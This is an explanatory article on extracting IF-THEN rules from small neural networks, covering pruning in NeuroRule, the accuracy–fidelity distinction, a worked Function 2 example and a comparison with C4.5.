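# Rule extraction from small neural networks, compared with other post-hoc explanations

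## What does rule extraction from a neural network produce?

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into IF-THEN rules that a person can read and a computer can run. For example, a bank's network might take in an applicant's income and debts and return "approve" or "refuse". The extracted rules would return the same or nearly the same answers, using conditions such as "income above 40,000". Rule extraction is a post-hoc explanation method because it explains a model that has already been trained. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, wanted the result to be understandable to people and close to the network's predictions. These aims often conflict. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, trace the conflict to the step that replaces continuous values with a few discrete levels, which makes rules possible but loses information.

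### The network and its weights

Most of this work concerns the feedforward classifier, a network in which values pass in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to the outputs. With one hidden layer, n inputs and m hidden units, it computes:

```
hidden unit j:   hⱼ = σ(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ)
output unit k:   oₖ = σ(vₖ₁h₁ + vₖ₂h₂ + … + vₖₘhₘ + cₖ)
```

Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b (its bias), and passes the sum through an activation function σ. A common choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The output units do the same with the hidden activations. With one output unit per class, the network predicts the class whose output is highest. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the labels in the training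 data. Such a network counts as small if it has one or two hidden layers and at most a few dozen hidden units.

Everything the network has learned is in its weights and biases, which anyone with access to it can print out, but they do not explain its decisions. Craven gives several reasons. One is that there are so many of them. A network with 20 inputs, 5 hidden units and 2 outputs already has 117, and typical networks have hundreds or thousands. Another is that the effect of one input can depend on the others. Suppose one hidden unit switches on when x₁ is true and x₂ is false, another switches on when x₂ is true and x₁ is false, and both push the output up. Making x₁ true then raises the output if x₂ is false and lowers it if x₂ is true, and no single weight on x₁ shows this. The hidden units also do not usually represent concepts that have names. A concept that matters in the problem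 often corresponds to a pattern of activation across many hidden units, and each unit is part of several such patterns.

### Forms of rule

Craven illustrates the task with a network so small that it has no hidden layer at all. It has five true/false inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) and one output unit, and it predicts the class y whenever

```
6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0
```

Three conjunctive rules, that is, rules whose conditions must all hold, describe it completely:

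```
IF x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃       THEN y
IF x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₅   THEN y
IF x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₅   THEN y
```

The rule "if x₁, x₂ and NOT x₅, then y" holds for every case it covers. The two true inputs contribute 6 + 4, x₅ contributes nothing, and the bias subtracts 9, which leaves 1. The remaining inputs, x₃ and x₄, can only add 0 or 4 in total, so the sum stays above zero. Craven and Shavlik work through the same network in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997) and show that the rule cannot be any shorter. Without the condition NOT x₅ (many papers call a condition a "literal"), the sum can range from −3 to 5, so the network does not always predict y. With discrete inputs there are finitely many cases, so a finite set of rules can always describe the network exactly. Continuous inputs require ranges, such as "x₁ between 0.3 and 0.5", and usually discretisation, which replaces a continuous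 value with one of a few levels.

Conjunctive rules are the commonest kind of what El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, call propositional rules. Their systematic review lists three other forms. An M-of-N rule requires that at least M of N listed conditions hold. Combined with one ordinary condition, it compresses the three rules above into a single line:

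```
IF x₁ AND at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, NOT x₅} THEN y
```

An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. Its name comes from the boundary it draws, which runs at an angle to the input axes. For the same network:

```
IF 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ > 9 THEN y
```

This is only the network's formula with the 9 moved to the other side. It is exact and short, but hardly easier to follow than the weights. Decision trees that split on such sums have the same drawback. Duch observes in *Understanding the data* that on some data these trees are smaller and perform significantly better than trees that test one input at a time, but that their rules are harder to understand.

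A fuzzy rule uses words of degree:

```
IF income is high AND debt is low THEN approve
```

In a fuzzy rule, an income can be "high" to degree 0.7, for example, so several rules may each partly apply to the same applicant, and the system needs a way to combine them. The other forms of rule are crisp, meaning that a condition either holds or does not.

It also matters how the rules fit together. In an unordered rule set each rule is a claim that a reader can check by itself, and a default class takes care of the cases that no rule covers. The three conjunctive rules above are such a set if "not y" is the default. They cover 8 of the 32 possible inputs, and the other 24 fall to the default. If a set has rules for different classes, two of them may apply to the same case, and the set then needs a vote or a priority to settle the matter. An ordered rule list (or decision list) avoids such conflicts,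 because the first rule whose conditions hold decides. This list classifies all 32 inputs exactly as the network does:

```
1. IF NOT x₁       THEN not y
2. IF x₂ AND x₃    THEN y
3. IF x₅           THEN not y
4. IF x₂ OR x₃     THEN y
5. OTHERWISE       not y
```

The list's rules are shorter, but a reader cannot interpret each one on its own. Rule 4 is true of the network only for cases that rules 1 to 3 did not match, so its full condition also includes x₁ and NOT x₅. Comparing a list with a set by the number of conditions therefore makes the list look simpler than it is.

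### The taxonomy of 1995

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, proposed the classification that most later surveys have followed. It describes a method by the form of its rules, how much of the network's internal structure it uses, whether it needs a special architecture or training, the quality of its rules, and how much computation it needs. Later authors mostly focused on the use of internal structure, for which the taxonomy has three classes.

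Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit separately and then join them. Craven gives a schematic example with three hidden units:

```
IF x₁ AND x₂            THEN h₁
IF x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄     THEN h₂
IF x₅                   THEN h₃
IF h₁ OR h₂ OR h₃       THEN y
```

Substituting the conditions for h₁, h₂ and h₃ into the last line removes the hidden units and leaves rules from inputs to class. This works only if each hidden unit's activation is always close to 0 or 1, which *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* lists among the assumptions behind almost every extraction method of its time. Logistic units can take any value in between, so a decompositional method must either train the network towards these extremes or discretise the activations afterwards. NeuroRule (1995), by Lu, Setiono and Liu, is a decompositional method.

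Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which queries the network and builds a decision tree from the answers. The procedure does not require the model to be a neural network. Eclectic methods use the network's internal units but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify validity interval analysis as eclectic. Sebastian Thrun's method checks a candidate rule about the inputs by working out the range of activation each unit can have under that rule.

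In Craven's judgement, methods that extract rules one unit at a time usually apply to fewer kinds of network but need less computation than methods that search for rules directly from inputs to outputs.

### Accuracy, fidelity and the other criteria

Under "quality" the taxonomy has four criteria. Accuracy compares the rules with the true labels, and fidelity compares them with the network:

```
accuracy = (number of cases where rules(x) = true label) / (number of cases)
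fidelity = (number of cases where rules(x) = network(x)) / (number of cases)
```

Consistency is the degree to which the rules give the same predictions when the network is retrained. Comprehensibility is whether people can understand the rules. Researchers usually use size as a proxy for it, counting the rules and the conditions per rule, although Townsend and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure comprehensibility.

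Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse, since both are percentages of matching predictions. Here are ten invented cases with two classes, A and B:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Network | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | A |
| Rules | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | B |

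The network is wrong on cases 5, 9 and 10, so its accuracy is 70%. The rules differ from it only on case 10, which gives them a fidelity of 90%. They are right on that case, and their accuracy is therefore 80%. If they had differed only on case 1, where the network is right, their fidelity would still be 90% but their accuracy would be 60%. Rules can be more or less accurate than the network, but the difference cannot exceed the share of cases on which the two disagree, which is 10% here.

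For someone who wants to replace the network with the rules, the relevant figure is accuracy. Someone who wants to know what the network does needs fidelity, including on the cases the network gets wrong. The rules in the table reproduce its mistakes on cases 5 and 9, as a good explanation should. Fidelity also depends on the test cases, so the figure means little without a description of them.

### Rules among other explanations

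A post-hoc explanation can be global, covering all inputs, or local, covering a single prediction or its neighbourhood. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) adds a semi-local category between them, for explanations of a group of similar inputs. Rule extraction is mostly global, since 78 of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted describe the whole network and only 3 describe a single decision. Older papers use these terms differently. Craven calls a method "local" if it extracts rules unit by unit and "global" if it links inputs directly to outputs.

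Explanations also differ in form. A rule gives conditions and a class, whereas a feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, are local and numerical, so they differ from a global rule set in both scope and form. Scope and form are independent, since a rule can also explain a single prediction and numbers can also be used to rank features by importance over all inputs.

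Zhang and colleagues rank rules above attributions in explanatory power because rules are explicit. A rule states the reason for a prediction, which the reader of a map of important features has to work out. But they define interpretability so broadly that the source code of the Linux operating system qualifies, even though it might overwhelm a developer. A set of a thousand rules would also qualify, but explicit rules help the reader only if there are few enough to follow.

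Methods that prune the network before extracting rules don't quite fit the label "post-hoc". El Mekkaoui and colleagues class them as intrinsic because they simplify the network to make extraction feasible. These methods still extract the rules after training, but the rules describe the simplified network, which may not give the same output as the original on every input.

### History, and why the networks were shallow

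El Mekkaoui and colleagues searched the major academic databases for papers from any year and selected 89 for their review. The earliest method dates from 1988, when Saito and Nakano published a medical diagnosis system that searched a network for rules. Many more followed in the 1990s, and in 1996 the NIPS conference on neural networks held a workshop on the subject. The number of papers then fell, possibly because interest in neural networks had also fallen. It has risen again in recent years as interpretability has become a concern.

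Most of these methods suit networks with no more than three hidden layers, partly because the early work dealt with the networks of its time, which had one hidden layer or very few. The larger obstacle is the number of possible rules to search. In a conjunctive rule, each true/false input can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, which is 59,049 for ten inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Decompositional methods search one unit at a time, but they must then chain the results from layer to layer. Townsend and colleagues, who extracted rules from image-recognition networks, report that information is lost as the chain grows.

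El Mekkaoui and colleagues also question the unit-by-unit approach because it treats each hidden unit as a meaningful yes-or-no concept, when the meaning may lie in groups of units. They therefore favour surrogates for deep networks, which are simpler models fitted to the network's predictions, and accept that these are only approximations. The search through input combinations is more manageable in a small network, and removing connections shrinks it quickly. A unit with 20 true/false inputs has 1,048,576 combinations to consider, but only 32 after pruning to 5 inputs.

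## How is a small network pruned before extraction?

Pruning comes first because each connection removed from a hidden unit can halve the number of input patterns to examine. Even a unit with seven connections can receive 128 patterns, and Lu and colleagues warn that its rules can be long and complex. Their method, NeuroRule (1995), trains a network with one hidden layer, removes connections while accuracy stays above a chosen level, and then extracts rules.

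### Training towards small weights

Pruning is easier if training has already brought many weights close to zero. NeuroRule (1995) starts with more hidden units than the problem is likely to need and minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error:

```
E = − Σ [ t log o + (1 − t) log(1 − o) ]
```

The sum runs over all training cases and output units. Here o is the output and t its target, which is 1 for the output unit of the correct class and 0 for the others. The other quantity is a penalty on the weights w of both layers:

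```
P = ε₁ Σ βw²/(1 + βw²)  +  ε₂ Σ w²
```

Setiono, one of the three developers of NeuroRule (1995), explains in *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks* (1997) that the first term discourages unnecessary connections and the second stops the weights from becoming too large. The first term works because the fraction levels off as the weight grows. With β = 10, the value that Goh and Abidi (1999) chose in *Re-visiting Backpropagation Network Optimization*, the fraction is 0.09 for a weight of 0.1, 0.91 for a weight of 1 and 0.99 for a weight of 3. Shrinking a weight from 3 to 1 therefore lowers the fraction by only 0.08, while shrinking it from 1 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.82. As a result, training leaves the large weights mostly alone and drives the small ones towards zero, unless they help to reduce the error.

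The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the balance between accuracy and simplicity. Raising them allows more connections to be pruned later but makes the network less accurate. Goh and Abidi found that a stronger penalty helped pruning only up to a point, beyond which their networks no longer trained properly.

Before pruning, for every training case that the network classifies correctly, each output must also lie within a margin η₁ of its target, where η₁ is below 0.5. Pruning can then move the outputs further from their targets by part of the gap between η₁ and 0.5.

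### The two removal tests

Reed and Marks (1999), in *Pruning Algorithms*, describe a brute-force method for finding superfluous connections. It sets each weight to zero in turn, runs all the training cases through the network, and restores the weight if the error rises too much. With W weights and M cases, one pass takes on the order of MW² operations. That is about 149 million for 386 weights and 1,000 cases, and several passes are usually necessary.

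The tests in NeuroRule (1995) need only the weights. Let w be the weight from an input to a hidden unit, and v the weight from that hidden unit to an output unit:

```
remove w  if  |v × w| ≤ 4η₂  for every output unit
remove v  if  |v| ≤ 4η₂
```

The number η₂ is a second margin, chosen so that η₁ + η₂ is less than 0.5. The factor of 4 comes from the slope of the logistic function, as one can see by following the removal of w through the network:

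1. The inputs are 0 or 1, so setting w to zero changes the hidden unit's sum by at most |w|.
2. The hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as their activation function. Its values lie between −1 and 1 and its slope is never more than 1, so the hidden activation also changes by at most |w|.
3. The output unit multiplies this activation by v, so its own sum changes by at most |v × w|.
4. The output unit applies the logistic function σ, whose slope is σ(1 − σ). The slope is greatest where σ = ½, and there it is ¼. The output therefore changes by at most |v × w|/4.

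If |v × w| is at most 4η₂, the output changes by at most η₂. The hidden activation lies between −1 and 1, so removing v changes the output unit's sum by at most |v| and the output by at most |v|/4.

Before the removal, the output for the correct class was at least 1 − η₁ and every other output was at most η₁. Afterwards, the correct output is still above 0.5 and the others are still below 0.5, so the prediction doesn't change. For example, if η₁ = 0.35 and η₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.4. A connection with w = 0.2 and v = 1.5 has a product of 0.3, so it can be removed. Removing it changes the output by at most 0.075, so an output of 0.65 falls to no less than 0.575.

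This argument covers only one removal, but the algorithm removes every connection that meets the criterion before it checks the network again. Two removals that each shift the output by 0.1 could lower it from 0.65 to 0.45 and change the prediction. The combined shift may be much smaller than the bound suggests, since the bound assumes the steepest slope everywhere and individual shifts can cancel out. But this isn't guaranteed, so the network needs retraining to adjust the remaining weights and make up for the missing ones. The argument also applies only to training cases that the network classifies correctly, and a new case may have outputs outside the margin even before pruning.

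Goh and Abidi repeated the derivation for hidden units that use the logistic function. The slope in the second step is then also at most ¼, which raises the limit for w from 4η₂ to 16η₂. On two small datasets, pruning removed more connections from these networks than from networks with tanh units, but not four times as many. A fourfold gain was unlikely because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so a logistic unit needs incoming and outgoing weights twice as large to have the same effect as a tanh unit, which makes the product v × w four times as large too.

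### The pruning loop

The whole pruning phase of NeuroRule (1995) is a loop around these tests:

1. Train the fully connected network until it reaches the required accuracy and its correct predictions meet the margin η₁.
2. Remove every input weight w that passes its test.
3. Remove every output weight v that passes its test.
4. If no weight has passed either test, remove the input weight with the smallest product |v × w|, counting the largest product if there are several output units.
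5. Retrain the network. If it is still accurate enough, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, and keep the last network that was accurate enough.

Step 4 does not guarantee that the rest of the network can take over what the removed connection contributed. The only safeguard is the accuracy check in step 5. Without step 4, pruning would end once the negligible weights were gone. An input that has lost all its connections no longer affects the output and is removed.

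### Function 2

Lu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on artificial data from a database benchmark. Each record describes a person by nine attributes: salary, commission, age, education level, make of car, zip code, house value, years of house ownership and size of loan. The benchmark has ten functions that sort these people into two groups. Function 2 puts a person in Group A if one of these lines holds, and otherwise in Group B:

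```
age < 40         AND   50,000 ≤ salary ≤ 100,000
40 ≤ age < 60    AND   75,000 ≤ salary ≤ 125,000
age ≥ 60         AND   25,000 ≤ salary ≤ 75,000
```

Only age and salary matter, but commission shows whether a salary is below 75,000. In these data, people who earn 75,000 or more receive no commission, and everyone else receives at least 10,000.

To obtain true/false inputs, Lu and colleagues divided each numeric attribute into intervals and used a thermometer code, in which each input is 1 if the value has reached a certain threshold and 0 otherwise. Salary has six inputs, I₁ to I₆, with the highest threshold first. A salary of 60,000 is coded as 000111 because it has reached 25,000 and 50,000 but not 75,000, and the last input is always 1. The nine attributes use 86 inputs in total, and an 87th input, which is always 1, provides the bias.

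The network had four hidden units and two output units. Lu and colleagues count 386 connections, although their own formula gives 4 × (87 + 2) = 356. They trained the network on 1,000 random records and pruned it for as long as its accuracy on them stayed above 90%. This left 17 connections, three hidden units and seven inputs, with an accuracy of 96.3% on the training records. The surviving inputs are:

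| Input | Equals 1 if |
|---|---|
| I₁ | salary is at least 125,000 |
| I₂ | salary is at least 100,000 |
| I₄ | salary is at least 50,000 |
| I₅ | salary is at least 25,000 |
| I₁₃ | the person has a commission |
| I₁₅ | age is at least 60 |
| I₁₇ | age is at least 40 |

These are the thresholds of Function 2, except that pruning removed I₃, the input for a salary of 75,000, and the commission input takes its place. Pruning also removed all the inputs for education, car, zip code, house and loan. The three hidden units now have four, two and five inputs, which allow 16, 4 and 32 patterns. Before pruning, each unit had 86 true/false inputs besides the bias, which would allow about 8 × 10²⁵ patterns, though the thermometer code rules out most of them.

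The pruned network also classified all 1,000 test records correctly. Its errors on the training data may come from the 5% random perturbation that Lu and colleagues built into the data generator. If so, some of what pruning removed was noise. But Function 2 is a favourable case, because the true rule is short and all its thresholds fall exactly on the boundaries of the chosen intervals, and neither is guaranteed in a real dataset.

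### Other ways to simplify a network

The product test takes no account of how often an input is actually 1. A connection with a large weight fails the test even if its input is 1 in only two records out of a thousand. Sensitivity analysis uses the data as well, by estimating how much the error would change if a connection disappeared. Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev, in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, use the first derivative of the error:

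```
estimated change in error = (slope of E with respect to w) × (0 − w)
```

Training ends where the slope is zero, so an estimate made there would be zero for every weight. To avoid this, the method shifts the weights slightly at random several times and averages the slopes at these nearby points. It then makes one change at a time and retrains after each, which fits the single-removal argument better than removing a whole batch.

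Besides connections, Gorban and colleagues also remove inputs, whole units and biases. They limit how many connections each unit may keep, because a person can more easily name a unit that combines two or three things. They round the remaining weights to a few fixed values, ideally −1 and 1, and replace the smooth activation functions with thresholds or straight-line segments. The user chooses the order of these steps to suit the form of rule wanted.

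In one application, they predicted whether the governing party would win a US presidential election from the answers to 12 yes/no questions. They trained networks on the elections from 1860 to 1980, and pruning left five questions and two units. When they used different initial weights, network structures or pruning strategies, pruning kept the same four questions every time (one asked whether the governing party's primaries had been seriously contested), but the fifth varied. This variation is unsurprising because the 31 elections cover few of the 4,096 possible combinations of answers, so many different rules fit them.

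Gorban and colleagues report that networks with the same initial architecture often lead to different rules. They don't regard this as a defect, because a person can compare the rule sets and combine the best of them. That is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about elections, but not for someone who wants to explain one particular network, because rules taken from another network describe a different model.

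Soft weight-sharing, which Nowlan and Hinton devised to help networks generalise, makes weights alike instead of removing them. During training, a penalty pulls each weight towards one of a few common values, which are also adjusted. If three inputs of a unit end up with weights close to 2, their contribution to the unit's sum depends almost entirely on how many of them are true, as an M-of-N rule requires. In the small network of the previous section, the "at least 2 of" rule was possible because x₂, x₃ and x₅ had weights of the same size. A unit with such weights can keep many inputs and still have a short rule.

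González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) found in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* that removing connections can make another part of extraction harder. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 20 Boolean functions of 6 to 14 inputs until each network reproduced its function perfectly. They then tried two kinds of retraining. One removes connections one at a time, starting where the fewest neighbouring connections have been removed, and undoes a removal if retraining cannot restore accuracy to within one percentage point of the original. The other, polarisation, adds a penalty that pushes the tanh activations towards −1 or 1, so that each hidden unit's output is closer to binary.

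González (2017) gives the figures for each function in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, the thesis behind the paper. Averaged over the 20 functions, they are:

| Retraining | Connections removed | Average distance of hidden activations from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.71 |
| Pruning | 91% | 0.47 |
| Polarisation, then pruning | 57% | 0.88 |

Pruning alone removed nine in ten connections, but it also drew the activations towards the middle of their range. With fewer connections, each remaining unit has to use intermediate values to carry more information. Rules that treated every hidden unit as on or off therefore became clearly less accurate. When the activations were polarised before pruning, far fewer connections could be removed, but one threshold per unit was enough.

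Both kinds of retraining helped when the rules had to cover unseen cases. González and colleagues extracted rules from 25% of the input combinations and tested them on the rest. Rules from the pruned networks were more accurate than those of C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner that learns directly from the data, on 16 of the 20 functions. Without retraining, there was no significant difference from C4.5. On the parity function, which is true if an odd number of its eight inputs are true, every variant had an accuracy of about 50% or lower on unseen combinations. Every input to this function affects the answer in every case, so a rule cannot leave any of them out. The test conditions were easier than those of most real problems, because the functions were all free of noise and the networks had seen every possible input.

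### Which network do the rules explain?

The rules describe the pruned network, so they can mislead anyone who wants to know about the original. This matters when a bank still uses the original network to decide on loans and an applicant or an auditor asks for the reasons behind a decision. It is not a problem if the bank replaces the original with the rules or the pruned network, or if a researcher is only looking for patterns in data.

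Pruning is a particular concern for auditors because it can hide inputs that affect few decisions. Suppose a bank's network relies slightly on zip code, which changes the decision for five applicants in a thousand. Removing the zip code connections would barely affect accuracy, so a pruning algorithm is likely to remove them. The extracted rules would then contain no condition on zip code, even though the original network would still refuse some people because of where they live.

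The accuracies of the pruned and unpruned networks only limit how often the two can disagree. Lu and colleagues compare their pruned networks with the true labels but do not report how often the pruned and unpruned networks agree. They say the unpruned networks were more accurate. On five of the eight functions they discuss, the pruned network ended with a training accuracy between 90.1% and 91.9%, just above the 90% minimum. If an unpruned network is right on 97% of cases and its pruned version on 91%, they disagree on at least 6% of cases, and on as many as 12% if they never make a mistake on the same case.

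In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) measured how often pruned and unpruned models disagree, using two kinds of language model, BERT and BiLSTM. In each setting they trained 30 pruned and 30 unpruned models and counted the texts on which the two groups' majority predictions differed. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the groups differed on 3% to 8% of the sentence pairs with 20% of the weights removed, and on 5% to 26% with half removed, depending on the model and the pruning method. Even with half the weights removed, most pruning methods caused only tolerable losses of average accuracy. The models were less accurate on the disputed texts than on the others even before pruning, and pruning reduced their accuracy more on those texts.

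These models are far larger than the networks from which people extract rules, and majority votes do not show how often one network differs from its own pruned version, so the percentages don't apply to a network like the one for Function 2. The warning about averages still applies. The disagreements fell on hard cases, which matters because borderline applicants are probably among those most likely to ask for reasons.

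With a small network, it is easy to run the original network and the rules on the same cases and count how often they agree. González similarly scored the rules against the functions that the original networks reproduced perfectly, arguing that scoring them against the pruned networks would give pruning an unfair advantage. If only separate figures for pruning and extraction are available, they still limit the possible agreement. For example, if the rules match the pruned network on 98% of cases and the pruned network matches the original on 94%, the rules must match the original on between 92% and 96%. If that is too low, the bank can use the pruned network instead, provided that it is accurate enough, so that the rules describe the model that makes the decisions.

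## How are rules read from the pruned network?

Pruning leaves a network with few connections, but each hidden unit can still take any value between −1 and 1, which is too many values to write rules for. NeuroRule (1995) replaces each hidden activation with one of a few typical values. It then derives one small set of rules linking the hidden units to the classes and another linking the inputs to the hidden units, and combines them into rules that link the inputs directly to the classes.

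### The extraction algorithm

Lu and colleagues give the procedure in four steps:

1. Group the activations of each hidden unit into clusters, and put the average of its cluster in place of each activation. If the network is no longer accurate enough, make the clusters narrower and start again.
2. List every combination of cluster values, compute the network's output for each, and write rules that reproduce this table without error.
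3. For each cluster value in those rules, find the input patterns that lead to it, and write error-free rules for these as well.
4. Substitute the rules from step 3 into the rules from step 2.

The clustering goes through the training cases in order. The first activation starts a cluster. Each later activation joins the nearest cluster if it is within ε of the activation that started that cluster, and otherwise starts a new one. For example, if ε is 0.6 and a unit's activations on five cases are 0.95, 0.70, −0.90, 0.20 and 0.45, then 0.70 joins 0.95, −0.90 and 0.20 each start a new cluster because they are too far from the existing ones, and 0.45 joins 0.20. The cluster averages are 0.825, −0.90 and 0.325. If the case with 0.45 had come first, all the other positive values would have joined it, leaving two clusters. The order of the training data can therefore change the rules even though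 the network stays the same.

The choice of ε matters more. Founding values are always more than ε apart, so a unit can have at most four clusters if ε is 0.6 and at most twenty if it is 0.1. With three hidden units, the maximum number of combinations is 64 in the first case and 8,000 in the second. A large ε keeps the table short but moves the activations further from their real values. The accuracy check in step 1 is meant to detect any resulting harm, but like the check during pruning, it measures only accuracy, so it misses changes that cancel out.

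### Function 2, from activations to rules

In the pruned network for Function 2, with ε at 0.6, the activations on the 1,000 training records formed these clusters:

| Hidden unit | Cluster values |
|---|---|
| h₁ | −1, 0, 1 |
| h₂ | 0, 1 |
| h₃ | −1, 0.24, 1 |

There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The network's output for Group A is as follows, and its output for Group B is 1 minus this number:

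| | h₁ = −1 | h₁ = 0 | h₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ = 0, h₃ = −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| h₂ = 0, h₃ = 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| h₂ = 0, h₃ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| h₂ = 1, h₃ = −1 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| h₂ = 1, h₃ = 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| h₂ = 1, h₃ = 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five of the 18 outputs are above 0.5. Three of them fill the first row, where the value of h₁ makes no difference, so three rules are enough:

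```
IF h₂ = 0 AND h₃ = −1                THEN Group A
IF h₁ = −1 AND h₂ = 1 AND h₃ = −1    THEN Group A
IF h₁ = −1 AND h₂ = 0 AND h₃ = 0.24  THEN Group A
OTHERWISE Group B
```

These rules mention only five of the eight cluster values, so step 3 can ignore the rest. As a reminder, I₁, I₂, I₄ and I₅ mark salaries of at least 125,000, 100,000, 50,000 and 25,000, I₁₃ marks a commission, and I₁₅ and I₁₇ mark ages of at least 60 and 40. Lu and colleagues found these rules for the hidden units:

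```
h₁ = −1     IF  I₁₃ = 1
            OR  I₁ = 0, I₁₃ = 0, I₁₅ = 0, I₁₇ = 1
h₂ = 1      IF  I₂ = 1
            OR  I₁₇ = 1
h₂ = 0      IF  I₂ = 0, I₁₇ = 0
h₃ = −1     IF  I₁₃ = 0
            OR  I₅ = 1, I₁₅ = 1
h₃ = 0.24   IF  I₄ = 1, I₁₃ = 1, I₁₇ = 0
            OR  I₅ = 0, I₁₃ = 1, I₁₅ = 1
```

Substitution now means trying each combination of lines. The first intermediate rule needs h₂ = 0, which has one line, and h₃ = −1, which has two, so there are two candidates. One requires I₂, I₁₃ and I₁₇ to be 0. The other requires I₁₇ = 0 and I₁₅ = 1, which would make the person both under 40 and at least 60, so Lu and colleagues drop that candidate.

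The second intermediate rule has two alternatives for each of its three conditions, and so eight candidates. Four contradict themselves by requiring the same input to be both 0 and 1. Two more are special cases of the remaining two, which survive. The third intermediate rule has four candidates, and three of them again require an impossible age or contradict themselves. In terms of the original attributes, the four surviving rules are:

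```
1. IF salary < 100,000 AND commission = 0 AND age < 40            THEN Group A
2. IF salary ≥ 25,000 AND commission > 0 AND age ≥ 60             THEN Group A
3. IF salary < 125,000 AND commission = 0 AND 40 ≤ age < 60       THEN Group A
4. IF 50,000 ≤ salary < 100,000 AND commission > 0 AND age < 40   THEN Group A
   OTHERWISE Group B
```

Lu and colleagues print rule 4 without its commission condition. The omission doesn't change how anyone is classified, because rule 1 already puts people of that age and salary in Group A if they have no commission.

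At first sight these are not the rules of Function 2, which never mentions commission. But only people who earn less than 75,000 have one, so each condition on commission is also a condition on salary:

| Age | Rules | Salaries in Group A according to the rules | According to Function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1 and 4 | 75,000 to 100,000, or 50,000 to 75,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 3 | 75,000 to 125,000 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
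| 60 and over | 2 | 25,000 to 75,000 | 25,000 to 75,000 |

The two agree except on salaries that fall exactly on an upper limit, which Function 2 includes and the rules leave out.

The rules and Function 2 would also disagree if commissions were paid differently. The benchmark contains no 65-year-old with a salary of 110,000 and a commission, but rule 2 would put such a person in Group A and Function 2 would put them in Group B. The pruned network would make the same mistake as the rule, since these inputs give h₁ = −1, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = −1, for which the output is 0.92. Anyone who reads the rules can see that the network relies on commission, which they could not learn from an accuracy of 100%.

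### The comparison with C4.5

Lu and colleagues compared their pruned networks with the decision-tree learner C4.5 on eight of the benchmark's ten functions. They left out the other two because almost all the records fell into one group. Each learner had 1,000 training records and 1,000 test records, and the test accuracies were:

| Function | Pruned network | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
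| 2 | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| 6 | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| 7 | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 91.8% |

The network was more accurate on three functions and C4.5 on four. On average, the network scored 94.9% and C4.5 scored 94.5%. Lu and colleagues claim in their introduction that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than rules from decision trees, but this table does not support that. Their later description of the two as "comparable" fits the table better. The figures are also for the networks rather than the extracted rules, although they report that extraction preserved the networks' accuracy.

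The rule sets differ more clearly in size. For Function 2, C4.5 produced 18 rules, eight for Group A and ten for Group B, while NeuroRule (1995) produced four and a default rule. Two of the eight rules for Group A contain conditions on the value of the house or the size of the loan, which Function 2 does not depend on. The salary thresholds are close to the true ones but not exact, for example 98,469 instead of 100,000.

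NeuroRule (1995) had an advantage over C4.5 that Lu and colleagues do not discuss, though it follows from their tables. The network could split the data only at the boundaries of the chosen intervals, which include all the true thresholds of Function 2. C4.5 was given the raw numbers and had to estimate the thresholds from 1,000 records. If the salary intervals had been 30,000 wide instead of 25,000, the network could not have produced a rule with a limit of 100,000. A fairer test would have given C4.5 the same 86 true/false inputs.

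Function 4 shows what happens if the network is less accurate. This function uses education level, from 0 to 4, as well as age and salary. NeuroRule (1995) extracted five rules for Group A, and Lu and colleagues tested them on 10,000 new records:

| Rule for Group A | Records covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| age 40 to 59, education 0 or 1, salary 75,000 to 100,000 | 239 | 100.0% |
| age under 60, education 2 or more, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 1,463 | 92.3% |
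| age under 60, education 0 or 1, salary 50,000 to 75,000 | 503 | 78.3% |
| age 60 or over, education 0 or 1, salary under 75,000 | 597 | 89.4% |
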